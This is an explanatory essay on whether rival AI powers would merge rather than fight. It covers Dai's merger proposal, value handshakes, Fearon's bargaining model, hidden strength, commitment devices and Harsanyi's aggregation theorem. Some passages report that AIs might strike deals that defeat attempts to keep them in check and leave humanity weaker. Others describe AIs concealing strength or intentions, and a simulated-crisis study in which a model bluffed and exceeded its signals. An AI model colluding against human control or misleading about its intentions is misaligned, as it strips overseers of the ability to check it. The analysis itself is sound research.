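# Would rival powers with advanced AI merge rather than fight? The bargaining argument and its objections

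## What does it mean for rival AI powers to merge instead of fighting?

In discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a merger is an arrangement in which rivals either hand their resources to one agent or all change their own goals, so that everything they own is used to pursue a single agreed mix of their goals. Some writers on AI expect that two rivals with very capable AI would merge before they would go to war. They argue that war destroys things both sides could have used, so some deal would leave both better off than fighting. The most efficient way to carry out the best such deal, they argue, is to give everything to one agent that pursues both sides' goals, with weights the two sides have agreed on. The rivals may be AI systems acting on their own account, or states and companies that own AI systems. The claim was first made about AI systems, and it is easiest to understand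 in that case.

The usual example comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "The Hour I First Believed", which supplies most of the text of *Values handshakes*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one whose goal is to make thumbtacks. If the two fought, the loser might vanish altogether, both would divert resources to weapons, and the winner might end up so weak that a third party could destroy it. A losing AI might even wreck the universe out of spite or strategy. Two superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) could perhaps both predict the result, which would leave them little reason to fight. If both know that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60 per cent, Alexander suggests, each could replace itself with a successor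 they have designed together, which makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The successor could use each resource for whatever it suits best, and it would face any third party as a single power.

### Where the claim comes from

In a 16 July 2008 post to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed that AIs could merge. The post, *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), compares two AIs to two companies that can cooperate either by trading or by becoming one company. Dai argued that merging should suit AIs better than it suits companies, because an AI built to order has no private interests that someone must keep watching. The two AIs would build a third, whose goal is a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scales for how good each outcome is to an agent), and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would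 need to inspect the new AI only once, while building it. If this is right, Dai thought, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until it became a singleton, one agent with no rivals.

Dai raised the first doubt himself. Some minds may be unable to merge in this way but able to rewrite their own goals. A group of them could all adopt a common utility function if someone they trust checks that everyone has done it. This works until only two blocs remain, and Dai left open who would do the checking then.

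On 7 September, Dai (2008) raised a larger problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Two AIs that are each rational by the textbook standard may refuse to merge into a third that is rational by the same standard, for instance when one needs 60 per cent of the universe for paperclips and the other needs 60 per cent for staples. They might still agree to merge into an AI that breaks the textbook rules. In July, merging had meant taking the weighted average, but by September that was only one way to merge. Dai kept the general idea, and in his later LessWrong post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* he gave combining utility functions as an example of how AIs might coordinate more easily, and on a larger scale, than humans can.

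The idea has since come to be called a "value handshake", in a looser sense than Dai's. AISafety.info's *What is a "value handshake"?*, an entry in a volunteer-run guide to AI risk, applies the term both to AIs that divide the universe by military strength and to AIs that merge, which on this account they might do if their utility functions are compatible. According to the entry, if one of several AIs on Earth shares human goals, a handshake could leave humanity with a tolerable share of the result. But handshakes could also undermine attempts to keep dangerous AIs in check by setting them against each other, because the AIs might reach an agreement that leaves humanity weaker.

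By about 2024, the claim that rival powers would merge instead of fighting had appeared in the comments on *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a LessWrong post. The commenters were debating how many holders of AGI the world could tolerate (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can). One proposed a hundred AGIs, spread over governments, companies and rich individuals, in a balance of power where the weaker side gives way because it knows who would win. Someone replied that such a world would last a few years at most, because weapons favour the attacker and somebody would strike for full control before somebody else did. An advocate of mergers then argued that the hundred would not stay separate, because "they would immediately organize a merger". The advocate wrote that war is wasteful, that some better deal is always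 available, and that slightly better information technology would let the parties understand each other well enough to merge fairly.

The objector argued that in some wars the winner takes almost everything, and that a winner who cares mainly about the very long run will hardly mind the damage along the way. The objector also asked what would stop a party from agreeing to a fair split now and reneging later. Sharing source code, the usual proposal for building trust between AIs, seemed useless to the objector for AGIs made of neural networks. The advocate partly accepted the first point and conceded that one party might dominate the merger, depending on which weapons turn out to be decisive and how much everyone cares about near-term losses. The objector took "fair" in an unusual sense, to mean a split in proportion to each party's power to take what it wants, and asked what happens if such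 a split leaves everyone but the first mover dead.

### The terms

To illustrate the terms, suppose that 100 star systems lie between the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI. Half of them suit paperclips, and each of these can yield either two loads of paperclips or one load of thumbtacks. The other half suit thumbtacks, and each can yield either two loads of thumbtacks or one load of paperclips.

The paperclip AI's utility function is the number of loads of paperclips, and the thumbtack AI's is the number of loads of thumbtacks. A utility function ranks outcomes and also determines which gambles an agent will take. The agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Dai imagines an AI that assigns a value of 3 to the contents of a locked safe and 2 to the dollar it must pay to try a combination. If it is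 90 per cent sure of its guess, trying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the 2 it assigns to the dollar, so it pays. It is unclear whether real AI systems would behave like this. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines an argument, inspired by the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AGIs will act as if they were maximising expected utility. The argument does not require an AGI to have a list of utilities stored inside it.

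The disagreement point is what each party expects to get if they make no deal. Suppose the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 systems, ten of each kind. The winner would take the other 80, which would give it 120 loads of its product. By fighting, the paperclip AI can then expect 0.6 × 120 = 72 loads and the thumbtack AI 0.4 × 120 = 48. Neither will accept a deal that gives it less.

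An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for another. If the AIs use every system for the product it suits, they get 100 loads of each. This outcome is on the frontier because making more paperclips would then mean making fewer thumbtacks. An outcome of 90 loads of paperclips and 60 of thumbtacks is not, since both AIs would prefer 100 of each. The frontier has many other points, such as 110 loads of paperclips and 80 of thumbtacks, and the two AIs would disagree about whether that is better than 100 of each.

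A party's weight is the number that multiplies its utility before the utilities are added up. Suppose an agent maximises the total, with a weight of 0.6 for the paperclip AI and 0.4 for the thumbtack AI. In a system that suits thumbtacks, it compares 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for paperclips with 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for thumbtacks, and makes thumbtacks. In a system that suits paperclips, it compares 1.2 for paperclips with 0.4 for thumbtacks, and makes paperclips. It ends up with 100 loads of each.

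A 60-40 weighting of utilities therefore differs from Alexander's 60-40 mix of products, though the two are easy to confuse. In the example above, weights of 60-40 produced equal amounts of both products, and they would have produced only paperclips if every system had been equally good for both. There is also no agreed way to choose the weights. *Gains from trade*, another LessWrong post, recalls a project at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford that looked for a single rule for resolving negotiations. Maximising a weighted sum seemed clearly correct, but every way of setting the weights had problems.

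### War, division, treaty, merger

Writers on this subject tend to conflate several outcomes. Alexander counts an even split of the universe as a peace treaty, while AISafety.info counts a split by strength as a value handshake. The outcomes are worth distinguishing because they differ in how much each side has to trust the other afterwards.

In a war, the winner takes what survives. In a division, each side takes some territory or resources and guards them with its own forces, and neither owes the other anything beyond staying on its side of the line. A treaty adds promises that run on into the future, such as promises to trade, to limit weapons or to let inspectors in. Each side keeps its own goals under a treaty, and it keeps the means to break its word. After a merger there are no longer two sides with separate goals. For the hundred star systems, the four come out like this:

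| Outcome | What happens | Loads of paperclips | Loads of thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | The winner takes the 80 systems that survive | 72 (expected) | 48 (expected) |
| Division | The paperclip AI takes 60 systems and the thumbtack AI 40, half of each kind | 90 | 60 |
| Treaty | The same division, then a swap of 20 systems for 20 | 110, less the cost of policing | 80, less the cost of policing |
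| Merger | A successor AI runs all 100 systems with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 100 | 100 |

Both AIs do better under the division than in a war, but each is left holding some systems that would be more useful to the other. Under the treaty they swap some of these, but they also have to monitor each other, and the resources they use for this reduce their gain. The merger involves no swap to police. But the paperclip AI would still do better under this treaty if policing used up fewer than ten of its loads, so it has good reason to bargain before agreeing to merge on these terms.

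A pooled outcome is any arrangement in which rivals share control or proceeds by an agreed rule. A merger is the strongest kind. Two governments that jointly run one AI laboratory and split its income have a pooled outcome, but they have not merged, because each still wants what it wanted before.

### The argument in five steps

Dai's message and the comment about the hundred AGIs each leave part of the argument for merging unstated. The full argument goes as follows.

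1. Some deal exists that both rivals prefer to war, because war uses up things they could have shared.
2. The best deals lie on the Pareto frontier. Rivals who have found a deal short of the frontier can find another that at least one of them likes better and neither likes less, so capable rivals will keep going until they reach it.
3. A deal on the frontier amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the two utility functions, for some choice of weights.
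4. The cheapest way to carry out such a deal is to give everything to one agent, a successor AI that the rivals build together to maximise that sum.
5. Mutual transparency, which is each side's ability to check what the other side or the jointly built agent will do, lets both of them trust the handover.

Any one of these five can fail while the others hold. A deal may exist but be worth almost nothing to the weaker side, which is roughly what the objection about a winner who takes almost everything implies. The rivals may know the whole frontier and still fight over which point to choose, with the paperclip AI insisting on 110 and 80 and the thumbtack AI on 100 and 100. The weighted sum does not work for the two AIs that each need 60 per cent of the universe. A treaty may be so easy to police that a merger has no advantage over it. And transparency may be technically impossible for the rivals,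 or may reveal only what the other side intends today.

Some of these failures matter much more than others. If a weighted sum is the wrong description of the deal, the rivals can still keep the peace, and can even merge into an agent that uses another decision rule. If a single agent is not the most efficient way to carry out the deal, they can sign a treaty instead. A failure of transparency is more serious, because rivals need to check each other's compliance with a treaty just as they need to check a merger. If they can't, they may have to settle for a division that each side guards with its own weapons, and if they can't manage that either, they will fight.

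## Why should there be a deal that both sides prefer to war?

The argument for merging starts from the claim that war is wasteful, so some deal must be better for both sides. A precise form of this claim comes from research on wars between states. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Both sides know in advance that war will bring them losses, and even a side that expects to gain from war would gain more by getting the same result without fighting. Fearon was disagreeing with scholars who thought that rational states sometimes fight because no such settlement exists. In his view, scholars should explain why the two sides fail to find the settlement or fail to agree on it.

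### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B, which may be states or AI systems, want the same prize, which has a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. Whoever wins, the war does damage worth a to A and b to B, in the same units as the prize. A can then expect p − a from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − b.

If they settle instead, A takes a share x and B takes the remaining 1 − x. A does better than in a war if x is more than p − a. B does better if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − a and p + b to war, and these shares make up the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from war, so there is room for a deal whenever those losses are greater than zero. A change in p moves the range up or down but doesn't change its width.

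Suppose now that each of the star systems from before is equally useful to both sides. There are 100 units to share, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy 20 units, leaving 80 for the winner. War is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 units to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to B. Since B will insist on at least 32, A can get at most 68. Both sides prefer any split that gives A more than 48 but less than 68 units to fighting. That range is 20 units wide, the same amount that the war would destroy. In Fearon's terms, p is 60 units, a is 12 and b is 8.

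In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses this version of the model, in which war destroys a fixed share of the prize, to study conflict between humans and AGI. He accepts that peace is better for both sides than war, but thinks the conditions for finding a peaceful bargain may well be missing.

### Gamblers and thrones

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, and both sides know it exists. Second, neither side likes risk for its own sake. Third, the two sides can divide the prize in any proportion.

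The assumption about risk means that a party likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Fearon thinks this is plausible for state leaders, who normally want to keep their territory and power, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. The assumption is less obvious for an AI, which might have been built with almost any attitude to risk. Suppose both rivals value what they hold by its square, so that twice as much is four times as good. A would then want about 62 of the 100 units to give up its chance in a war, and B would want about 51, so no division would satisfy both.

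But these two could still avoid the war by drawing lots for the whole prize, with a 60 per cent chance for A. Each would get the gamble it likes, at the same odds as a war, and the 20 units would survive. So a taste for risk rules out a fixed division but not every peaceful deal.

A lottery also helps when the prize can't be divided, such as a throne. Fearon grants that an indivisible prize could make war rational, since there may be only a few possible outcomes and none that both sides prefer to war. He doubts that this happens often, because most disputes cover many issues and one side can usually pay the other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Where payment won't work, the parties can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts among families. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a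 dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and probably nobody suggested that the candidates alternate. They could have done so in principle, but Fearon thinks convention and domestic politics would have made it unworkable. Two AI systems might be bound by fewer such conventions.

A lottery solves the problem of dividing the prize, but only if both sides keep to the result. If the 100 units can't be divided and both sides are neutral about risk, then before the draw, any lottery that gives A a 48 to 68 per cent chance of winning is better for both than war. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, and a war would still be worth 32 units to it, so it will fight unless something binds it to the result.

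### Hidden strength

The remaining assumption, about the probability of victory, is more problematic. Even if there is one true probability, the rivals may estimate it differently. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts its own chance at 0.6. Since fighting would destroy 20 of the 100 units, A will insist on at least 64 units and B on at least 48. These demands add up to 112, so no deal can satisfy both. The rivals can be somewhat too optimistic and still have a deal that both prefer to war, as long as their two estimates add up to less than 1.25.

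To explain why rational rivals would disagree this much, Fearon borrows an argument from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, such as a secret plan or the true state of its forces. They could resolve the disagreement by pooling what they know, and both would gain from avoiding the war. But each also wants as large a share as possible, which gives it a reason to lie.

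To see how this can lead to war, suppose that B may have a hidden weapon. Without the weapon, A wins with probability 0.6 and B will accept no less than 32 units. With it, A's chance falls to 0.4 and B will accept no less than 48. A thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that B has the weapon, and makes a single demand that B can accept or reject. If A demands 52 units, B accepts in either case. If A demands 68, B accepts only if it has no weapon. If it has one, they fight, and the war is worth 0.4 × 80 = 32 units to A. The larger demand therefore brings A an average of 0.75 × 68 + 0.25 × 32 = 59 units. This is more than the certain 52, so A demands 68 and accepts a 25 per cent chance of war.

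B can't prevent this by announcing that it has the weapon, because B would also gain 16 units from a false announcement if A believed it. Fearon shows quite generally that if B loses nothing by making a claim, A does best to make the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war doesn't change. B can make its claim more believable by doing something that a weaker party would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops. But such moves often convince the other side precisely because they might start a war.

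Fearon's main historical case is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. Most historians agree that the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan could not reveal its plan without making victory less likely.

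Exaggeration also leads rivals to ignore true warnings. In July 1914 Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans for Serbia. When the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures, German leaders took little notice.

A party might also fight because others are watching. If it gives way in one dispute, they may conclude that fighting would hurt it badly, and Fearon notes that a leader might choose a destructive war to avoid giving that impression. This could matter in a world with a hundred AGIs, but much less once only two were left.

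### Would capable AI systems bluff?

Scott Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs avoid war because both can predict who would win. This assumes that each can see everything relevant about the other. A very capable AI may be better at working out its rival's strength but also at hiding its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that bargaining failures of this kind come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them by default. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) likewise argues that AGIs might fail to avoid conflicts that leave all of them worse off by their own standards.

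Goldstein thinks it will be harder than usual for humans and AI to judge who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. The two sides have never fought before, the weapons would be unfamiliar, and a biological weapon might not affect an AI at all. Humans and AIs might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and a bluff could have a larger effect when there is already so much uncertainty. Two AI systems of similar design would avoid some of these difficulties because they might reason in the same way, but they would still have no earlier wars to learn from.

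There is some evidence that language models can signal one thing while intending another. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) compared models' signals with their actions in simulated nuclear crises. Over 21 games, Anthropic's model Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels it did so only 27 per cent of the time, and in 70 per cent of cases it went further than it had signalled. It bluffed, threatening more than it then did, in 13 per cent of cases at low levels and in none at the highest. Simulated crises are weak evidence of how an AI would behave with real stakes, but this pattern would make a model hard for a rival to read, because its signals were most reliable at low levels of escalation, when least depended on them.

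A rival may also hide its intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling games from political science to two states competing over powerful AI. One state may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower its rival, and only that state knows whether it would use the lead to violate the other's sovereignty. If it would not, it wants to prove this so that the other state has no reason to attack first. But a state that does plan to use its lead has just as much reason to look harmless.

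### Two proposed remedies

One proposal is to make promises that depend on what the other side reveals. In the hidden-weapon example, A could promise to take 52 units if B proves that it has the weapon and 68 if it doesn't. An armed B would then show its weapon and keep 48 units, an unarmed B would keep 32, and there would be no war. A's average share would also rise from 59 to 64.

If B can prove its strength safely, it may not need a promise. An armed B would want to show its weapon, so A can take silence to mean that there isn't one. But this is harder when the proof itself would harm B. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could let in inspectors to confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The rival could then make a sneak attack that it would not have risked if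 it had to guess where the weak point was. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out, and if the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the two go to war.

Their solution is for each side to act through a device, such as a computer program, that can take account of the other side's device. The strong country's program reveals its secrets only if the rival's program is bound to reveal its own and to carry out an agreed settlement. Otherwise, it keeps its secrets and punishes the rival. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what it could get under punishment. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its own device alone.

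The model assumes that a party can refuse to disclose its strength but cannot fake it, so bluffing doesn't work. This is a strong assumption, because rivals have a strong incentive to bluff. The theorem also allows many equilibria, including wasteful ones, so the parties still have to coordinate on a good one. Di Giovanni and Clifton call the model an idealised standard and write that neither human institutions nor AI systems at the time of writing had the transparency it requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different parties' commitment devices may be incompatible.

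Even good inspections would leave B room to hide weapons, because B can prove that it has a weapon by showing it, but it is much harder to prove that it doesn't have another. B would have little reason to hide extra strength if it were negotiating honestly, since strength earns it a larger share, but it would have a very good reason if it meant to break the deal later.

The other proposal is that the rivals fight a small war, or simulate one, and accept the result as binding. Suppose they fight over a single unit and the winner takes everything. If this war destroys the same share of what they fight over as a full war would, it destroys only a fifth of a unit. A can then expect almost 60 units and B almost 40, against 48 and 32 from a full war. This works even for rivals who disagree about their chances of winning. If A puts its chance at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, A expects about 80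 units from the small war and B expects about 60. Both would prefer this to a full war, although no fixed division could have satisfied them both.

Bluffing about strength is pointless if a contest will measure it, but the contest has to measure strength accurately. A surprise weapon may work only once, so its owner won't want to use it in a small war unless it trusts the other side to honour the outcome. A simulation needs accurate information about both sides' forces, which gives each side a reason to exaggerate its own. The loser of either contest also still has nearly all its forces and, like the loser of a lottery, may prefer to fight. An arbiter that knew both sides' secrets and could enforce its verdict would solve these problems, but it would be very similar to the successor AI that the rivals are supposed to build after they agree on a deal.

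### When victory is cheap

The argument so far assumes that the losses from war are large. The objector in the LessWrong exchange about a hundred AGIs doubted that they would be for a winner who cares mainly about the distant future. This objection is consistent with Fearon's model, in which the costs a and b measure what the war destroys relative to what the parties stand to gain. The ruin of every factory on Earth would be a very large loss to a state that wanted a border province, but it might be trivial to an AI that hoped to use the resources of a galaxy for billions of years.

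The table shows how the 100-unit example changes when war destroys only one unit, and when A is almost certain to win.

| A's chance of winning | Units destroyed | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | A's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 48 | 32 | 48 to 68 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 59.4 | 39.6 | 59.4 to 60.4 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 79.2 | 0.8 | 79.2 to 99.2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98.01 | 0.99 | 98.01 to 99.01 |

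When the two sides would lose little by fighting, the range shrinks to a narrow band around p. A deal still exists, but it is easy to miss. The range vanishes if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than about 1.01, so a disagreement of two percentage points is enough to cause a war. Fearon suspected that private information does more harm when the range is small, and here the effect is severe. Talks, inspections and enforcement also use up resources, and if they take more than one unit in total, the rivals lose less by fighting.

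Risk aversion can widen the range of acceptable deals again. Suppose each side values its holdings by their square root, so that the first few units matter most. With a 0.6 chance of victory and only one unit destroyed, A would accept as little as 36 units to avoid the gamble, and B as little as 16. A's share could then be anything from 36 to 84. A side that cares about the far future might well be risk-averse in this way, since losing the war would mean losing all of that future. But it might instead value each additional galaxy as much as the last, in which case the range would stay narrow.

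Dislike of risk helps B little when A is nearly certain to win. With the same square-root values and a 0.99 chance of victory, A would still insist on about 97 units. B's best hope is to increase what A would lose by fighting. In the third row of the table, B has almost no chance of winning, yet a deal could leave it with as much as 20.8 units because war would cause A to lose about that much. In the last row, B can get at most 1.99. Goldstein expects the costs of conflict to fall as the gap in power grows, and he excludes extreme gaps from his analysis, comparing them to humans stepping on anthills. If he is right, a very weak party will usually be in the position shown in the last row, where a deal exists but offers it hardly more than defeat.

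## When does an efficient deal amount to maximising one weighted sum of utilities?

Rivals who agree that some deal is better than war still have to specify which one. According to the argument for merging, a pair of weights should be enough, because any deal on the Pareto frontier maximises a weighted sum of their two utility functions. This is partly correct if the rivals have the same beliefs about the world and are willing to draw lots. But the same weights may fit many deals, so a successor AI that maximises the sum could carry out a deal its makers never agreed to. If the rivals' beliefs differ, fixed weights may not be enough, because the best deals shift weight over time towards whichever side predicts events better.

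### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known case for adding up utilities is the aggregation theorem John Harsanyi first presented in 1955. It became one of his main arguments for utilitarian ethics, as d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Harsanyi imagined a moral observer who ranks outcomes on behalf of a group. In a merger, the successor AI takes the observer's place.

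Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, gives a compact statement of the result, which applies to two rivals as follows. Suppose each rival ranks gambles by expected utility, and the successor does too. Suppose also that whenever one gamble is at least as good as another for both rivals, it is at least as good for the successor. The successor's utility function W must then have the form

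W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + c

where U₁ and U₂ are the rivals' utility functions and neither weight is negative. The constant c makes no difference to any choice.

The successor must be indifferent between two gambles whenever both rivals are, so its expected utility for a gamble can depend only on the rivals' two expected utilities. Because expected utilities are averages, a fair coin toss between two gambles gives each rival an expected utility halfway between those it gets from the two gambles, and the same must be true for the successor. The successor's expected utility can always average in step with the rivals' only if it is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant.

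Suppose the rivals reject weighted sums and build a successor that looks after whoever is worse off. It scores each outcome by the lower of the two utilities and maximises the average score. It can either give each rival 40 units for certain or toss a coin and give all 100 units to the winner. The certain outcome scores 40, and the toss scores 0 whichever way it lands, so the successor chooses the certain outcome. But both rivals would have preferred the toss, which gave each of them an expected 50 units. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about how an AI could combine the preferences of all humans, concludes that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead an AI to a choice that is bad for everyone.

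### The supporting line

A geometric result related to Harsanyi's theorem concerns the deals themselves rather than what a successor should want, and it holds even for rivals who never thought of adding up utilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses it to study an agent, such as a robot or a corporation, that acts on behalf of two parties.

Each plan that the rivals could adopt is a point on a graph with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. These points form the feasible set. If the rivals can draw lots to decide between any two plans, they can also reach every point on the straight line between those plans' points. A set with this property is convex, which means it has no dents or holes.

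If P is any point on the Pareto frontier, the points that are better than P for both rivals lie above it and to its right, in a quarter of the plane with its corner at P. None of these points is feasible, because otherwise P would not be on the frontier. The feasible set and the quarter-plane are therefore convex regions that do not overlap, and a straight line can always separate two such regions. The line must pass through P, since P belongs to the feasible set and is also the corner of the quarter-plane. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quarter-plane.

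All points on a line like this have the same value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, for some nonnegative weights that are not both zero. Points on the quarter-plane's side of the line have a higher value. No feasible point lies on that side, so P maximises the weighted sum among feasible points.

Conversely, if both weights are positive, a plan that maximises the weighted sum must be on the frontier, because any plan better for one rival and no worse for the other would have a higher sum.

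In the example with the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI, the hundred star systems can yield 150 loads of paperclips and no thumbtacks, 100 loads of each, or 150 loads of thumbtacks and no paperclips. On the graph, the frontier is two straight edges joining these points, with a corner at 100 loads of each. The table shows what a successor would do for each weight on the paperclip AI's utility, with the rest of the weight on the thumbtack AI's.

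| Weight of the paperclip AI | Loads of paperclips | Loads of thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | 0 | 150 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Anything from 0 to 100 | Between 150 and 100, to match |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 100 | 100 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Anything from 100 to 150 | Between 100 and 0, to match |
| More than 2/3 | 150 | 0 |

Weights of 60-40, 50-50 and 40-60 all lead to 100 loads of each, so the AIs get the same thing whichever they adopt.

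### What the weights mean

The proof starts with the deal and derives the weights from it. Some pair of weights will describe the result whether the rivals reached P by haggling, by tossing a coin or because one of them threatened the other. Maximising a weighted sum is therefore no evidence that a deal is fair. In an extreme example from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a machine that serves one player and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal, with weights of 1 and 0, but two nations would be unlikely to agree to build it.

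The weights also depend on the units each side uses to measure its utility. If the paperclip AI counted half-loads instead of loads, all its utilities would double, and its weight would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.3 for the successor to keep making the same choices. So a weight of 0.6 doesn't mean that a party's interests count for 60 per cent of the total, unless the rivals have agreed on how to compare a load of paperclips with a load of thumbtacks.

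Harsanyi wanted his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen and others objected. According to a commenter on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main complaint is that Harsanyi did not connect the utilities in his theorem to well-being, even if he showed that overall good is a weighted sum of them. Those utilities describe which gambles someone would take, and a person who hates risk isn't necessarily less happy than one who enjoys it.

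This objection doesn't affect the argument for merging, since the paperclip AI only needs to prefer the deal to war, not believe it is morally good. But the objection does count against defending a merger between AIs, or between states, on the grounds that its result is utilitarian.

### Flat frontiers

Weights cause a more practical problem when the rivals want to use them as instructions for a successor. Suppose A and B are dividing the 100 units from the war example, and each values every unit equally. If A gets x units and both weights are 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.5x + 0.5(100 − x) = 50 whatever x is, so the successor has no reason to choose one split over another. If one rival's weight is higher, even by 0.51 to 0.49, the successor gives that rival everything, so no pair of weights singles out a split of 58 to 42.

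The paperclip AI's favourite deal, with 110 loads of paperclips and 80 of thumbtacks, has the same problem. It lies on a flat stretch of the frontier, and it maximises the weighted sum only if the paperclip AI's weight is 2/3 and the thumbtack AI's is 1/3. With those weights, 100 loads of each gives the same sum, and so does 150 loads of paperclips with no thumbtacks. Critch warns that some outcomes on a flat stretch may be worse for one party than having no deal. The thumbtack AI could expect 48 loads from a war, but a successor with these weights could leave it with none and still be following its instructions.

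One remedy, which Critch suggests, is to change the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves. For instance, the successor could score a share of x units as x − 0.001x² instead of x, for both rivals. Each extra unit then counts for slightly less than the one before, and weights of about 0.509 for A and 0.491 for B lead to a split of 58 to 42. The weights have to be very precise, because a weight of 0.55 for A would give it 95 units. The successor would also depart slightly from the rivals' own preferences. It would rather give A 48 units for certain than a 50 per cent chance of 100, although A would prefer the gamble.

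The rivals can also leave the utility functions alone and draw lots for the weights before they merge. Every point on a flat edge is a mixture of its two ends, and the rivals can find weights that lead to each end. To get the equivalent of 110 and 80, the AIs could hold a draw with an 80 per cent chance of equal weights and a 20 per cent chance of weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The paperclip AI then expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110 loads, and the thumbtack AI expects 0.8 × 100 = 80. Since each AI values every load equally, the draw is as good for them beforehand as a guaranteed 110 and 80. However, the thumbtack AI has to accept a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing.

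### Two AIs that each need 60 per cent

Dai's two AIs have to draw lots if a deal is to benefit them both. Each needs 60 per cent of the universe, one for paperclips and the other for staples, and gets a utility of 1 if it reaches its target and 0 otherwise. Only one can succeed, but an agreement can still help them avoid outcomes in which both fail, such as a ruinous war or an even split of the universe.

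Suppose they build a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities. With everything under its control, it could reach 60 per cent paperclips with a probability of 0.95 or 60 per cent staples with a probability of 0.94. It can't pursue both, so it pursues only paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Changing the weights doesn't help. If the staple AI's weight rises by a little over 1 per cent, the successor makes only staples, and the paperclip AI refuses instead.

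As Dai points out, each AI should agree to merge only if this gives it close to a 50 per cent chance of success. That figure applies to two AIs of equal strength. A weaker one might accept a lower chance because it would expect less from a war. But both need a real chance, and a successor that maximises expected utility has no reason to give them both one, because it can never value a gamble more highly than the best of the gamble's possible results.

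But the two original AIs can toss a coin before they merge. If it lands heads, they build a successor that cares only about paperclips, and if it lands tails, one that cares only about staples. Before the toss, the paperclip AI has a 47.5 per cent chance of success and the staple AI a 47 per cent chance. If one of them is stronger, they can use a biased coin. The successor will be rational by the textbook standard either way.

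The pair of AIs, considered as a single agent, breaks the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states it, the axiom is that if one prospect is better than another, adding a chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which is better. The usual theory applies the same rule to prospects that are equally good. Suppose the pair considers a paperclip universe and a staple universe equally good. Then a coin toss between paperclips and staples should be exactly as good as a coin toss between staples and staples, which is staples for certain. But the pair prefers the toss between paperclips and staples to either universe, because it is the only option that both members will accept.

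Keeping such a preference could be dangerous for an agent. Suppose the rivals skip the toss and build a successor that maximises the product of their two chances of success, so that it will treat them fairly. Going straight for paperclips scores 0.95 × 0 = 0, while a coin toss scores 0.475 × 0.47, or about 0.22. So the successor tosses a coin, and it comes up paperclips. If the successor then considers its options afresh, the scores are the same, so it tosses again. It might go on like this forever, and the coin's owner could charge it for every toss.

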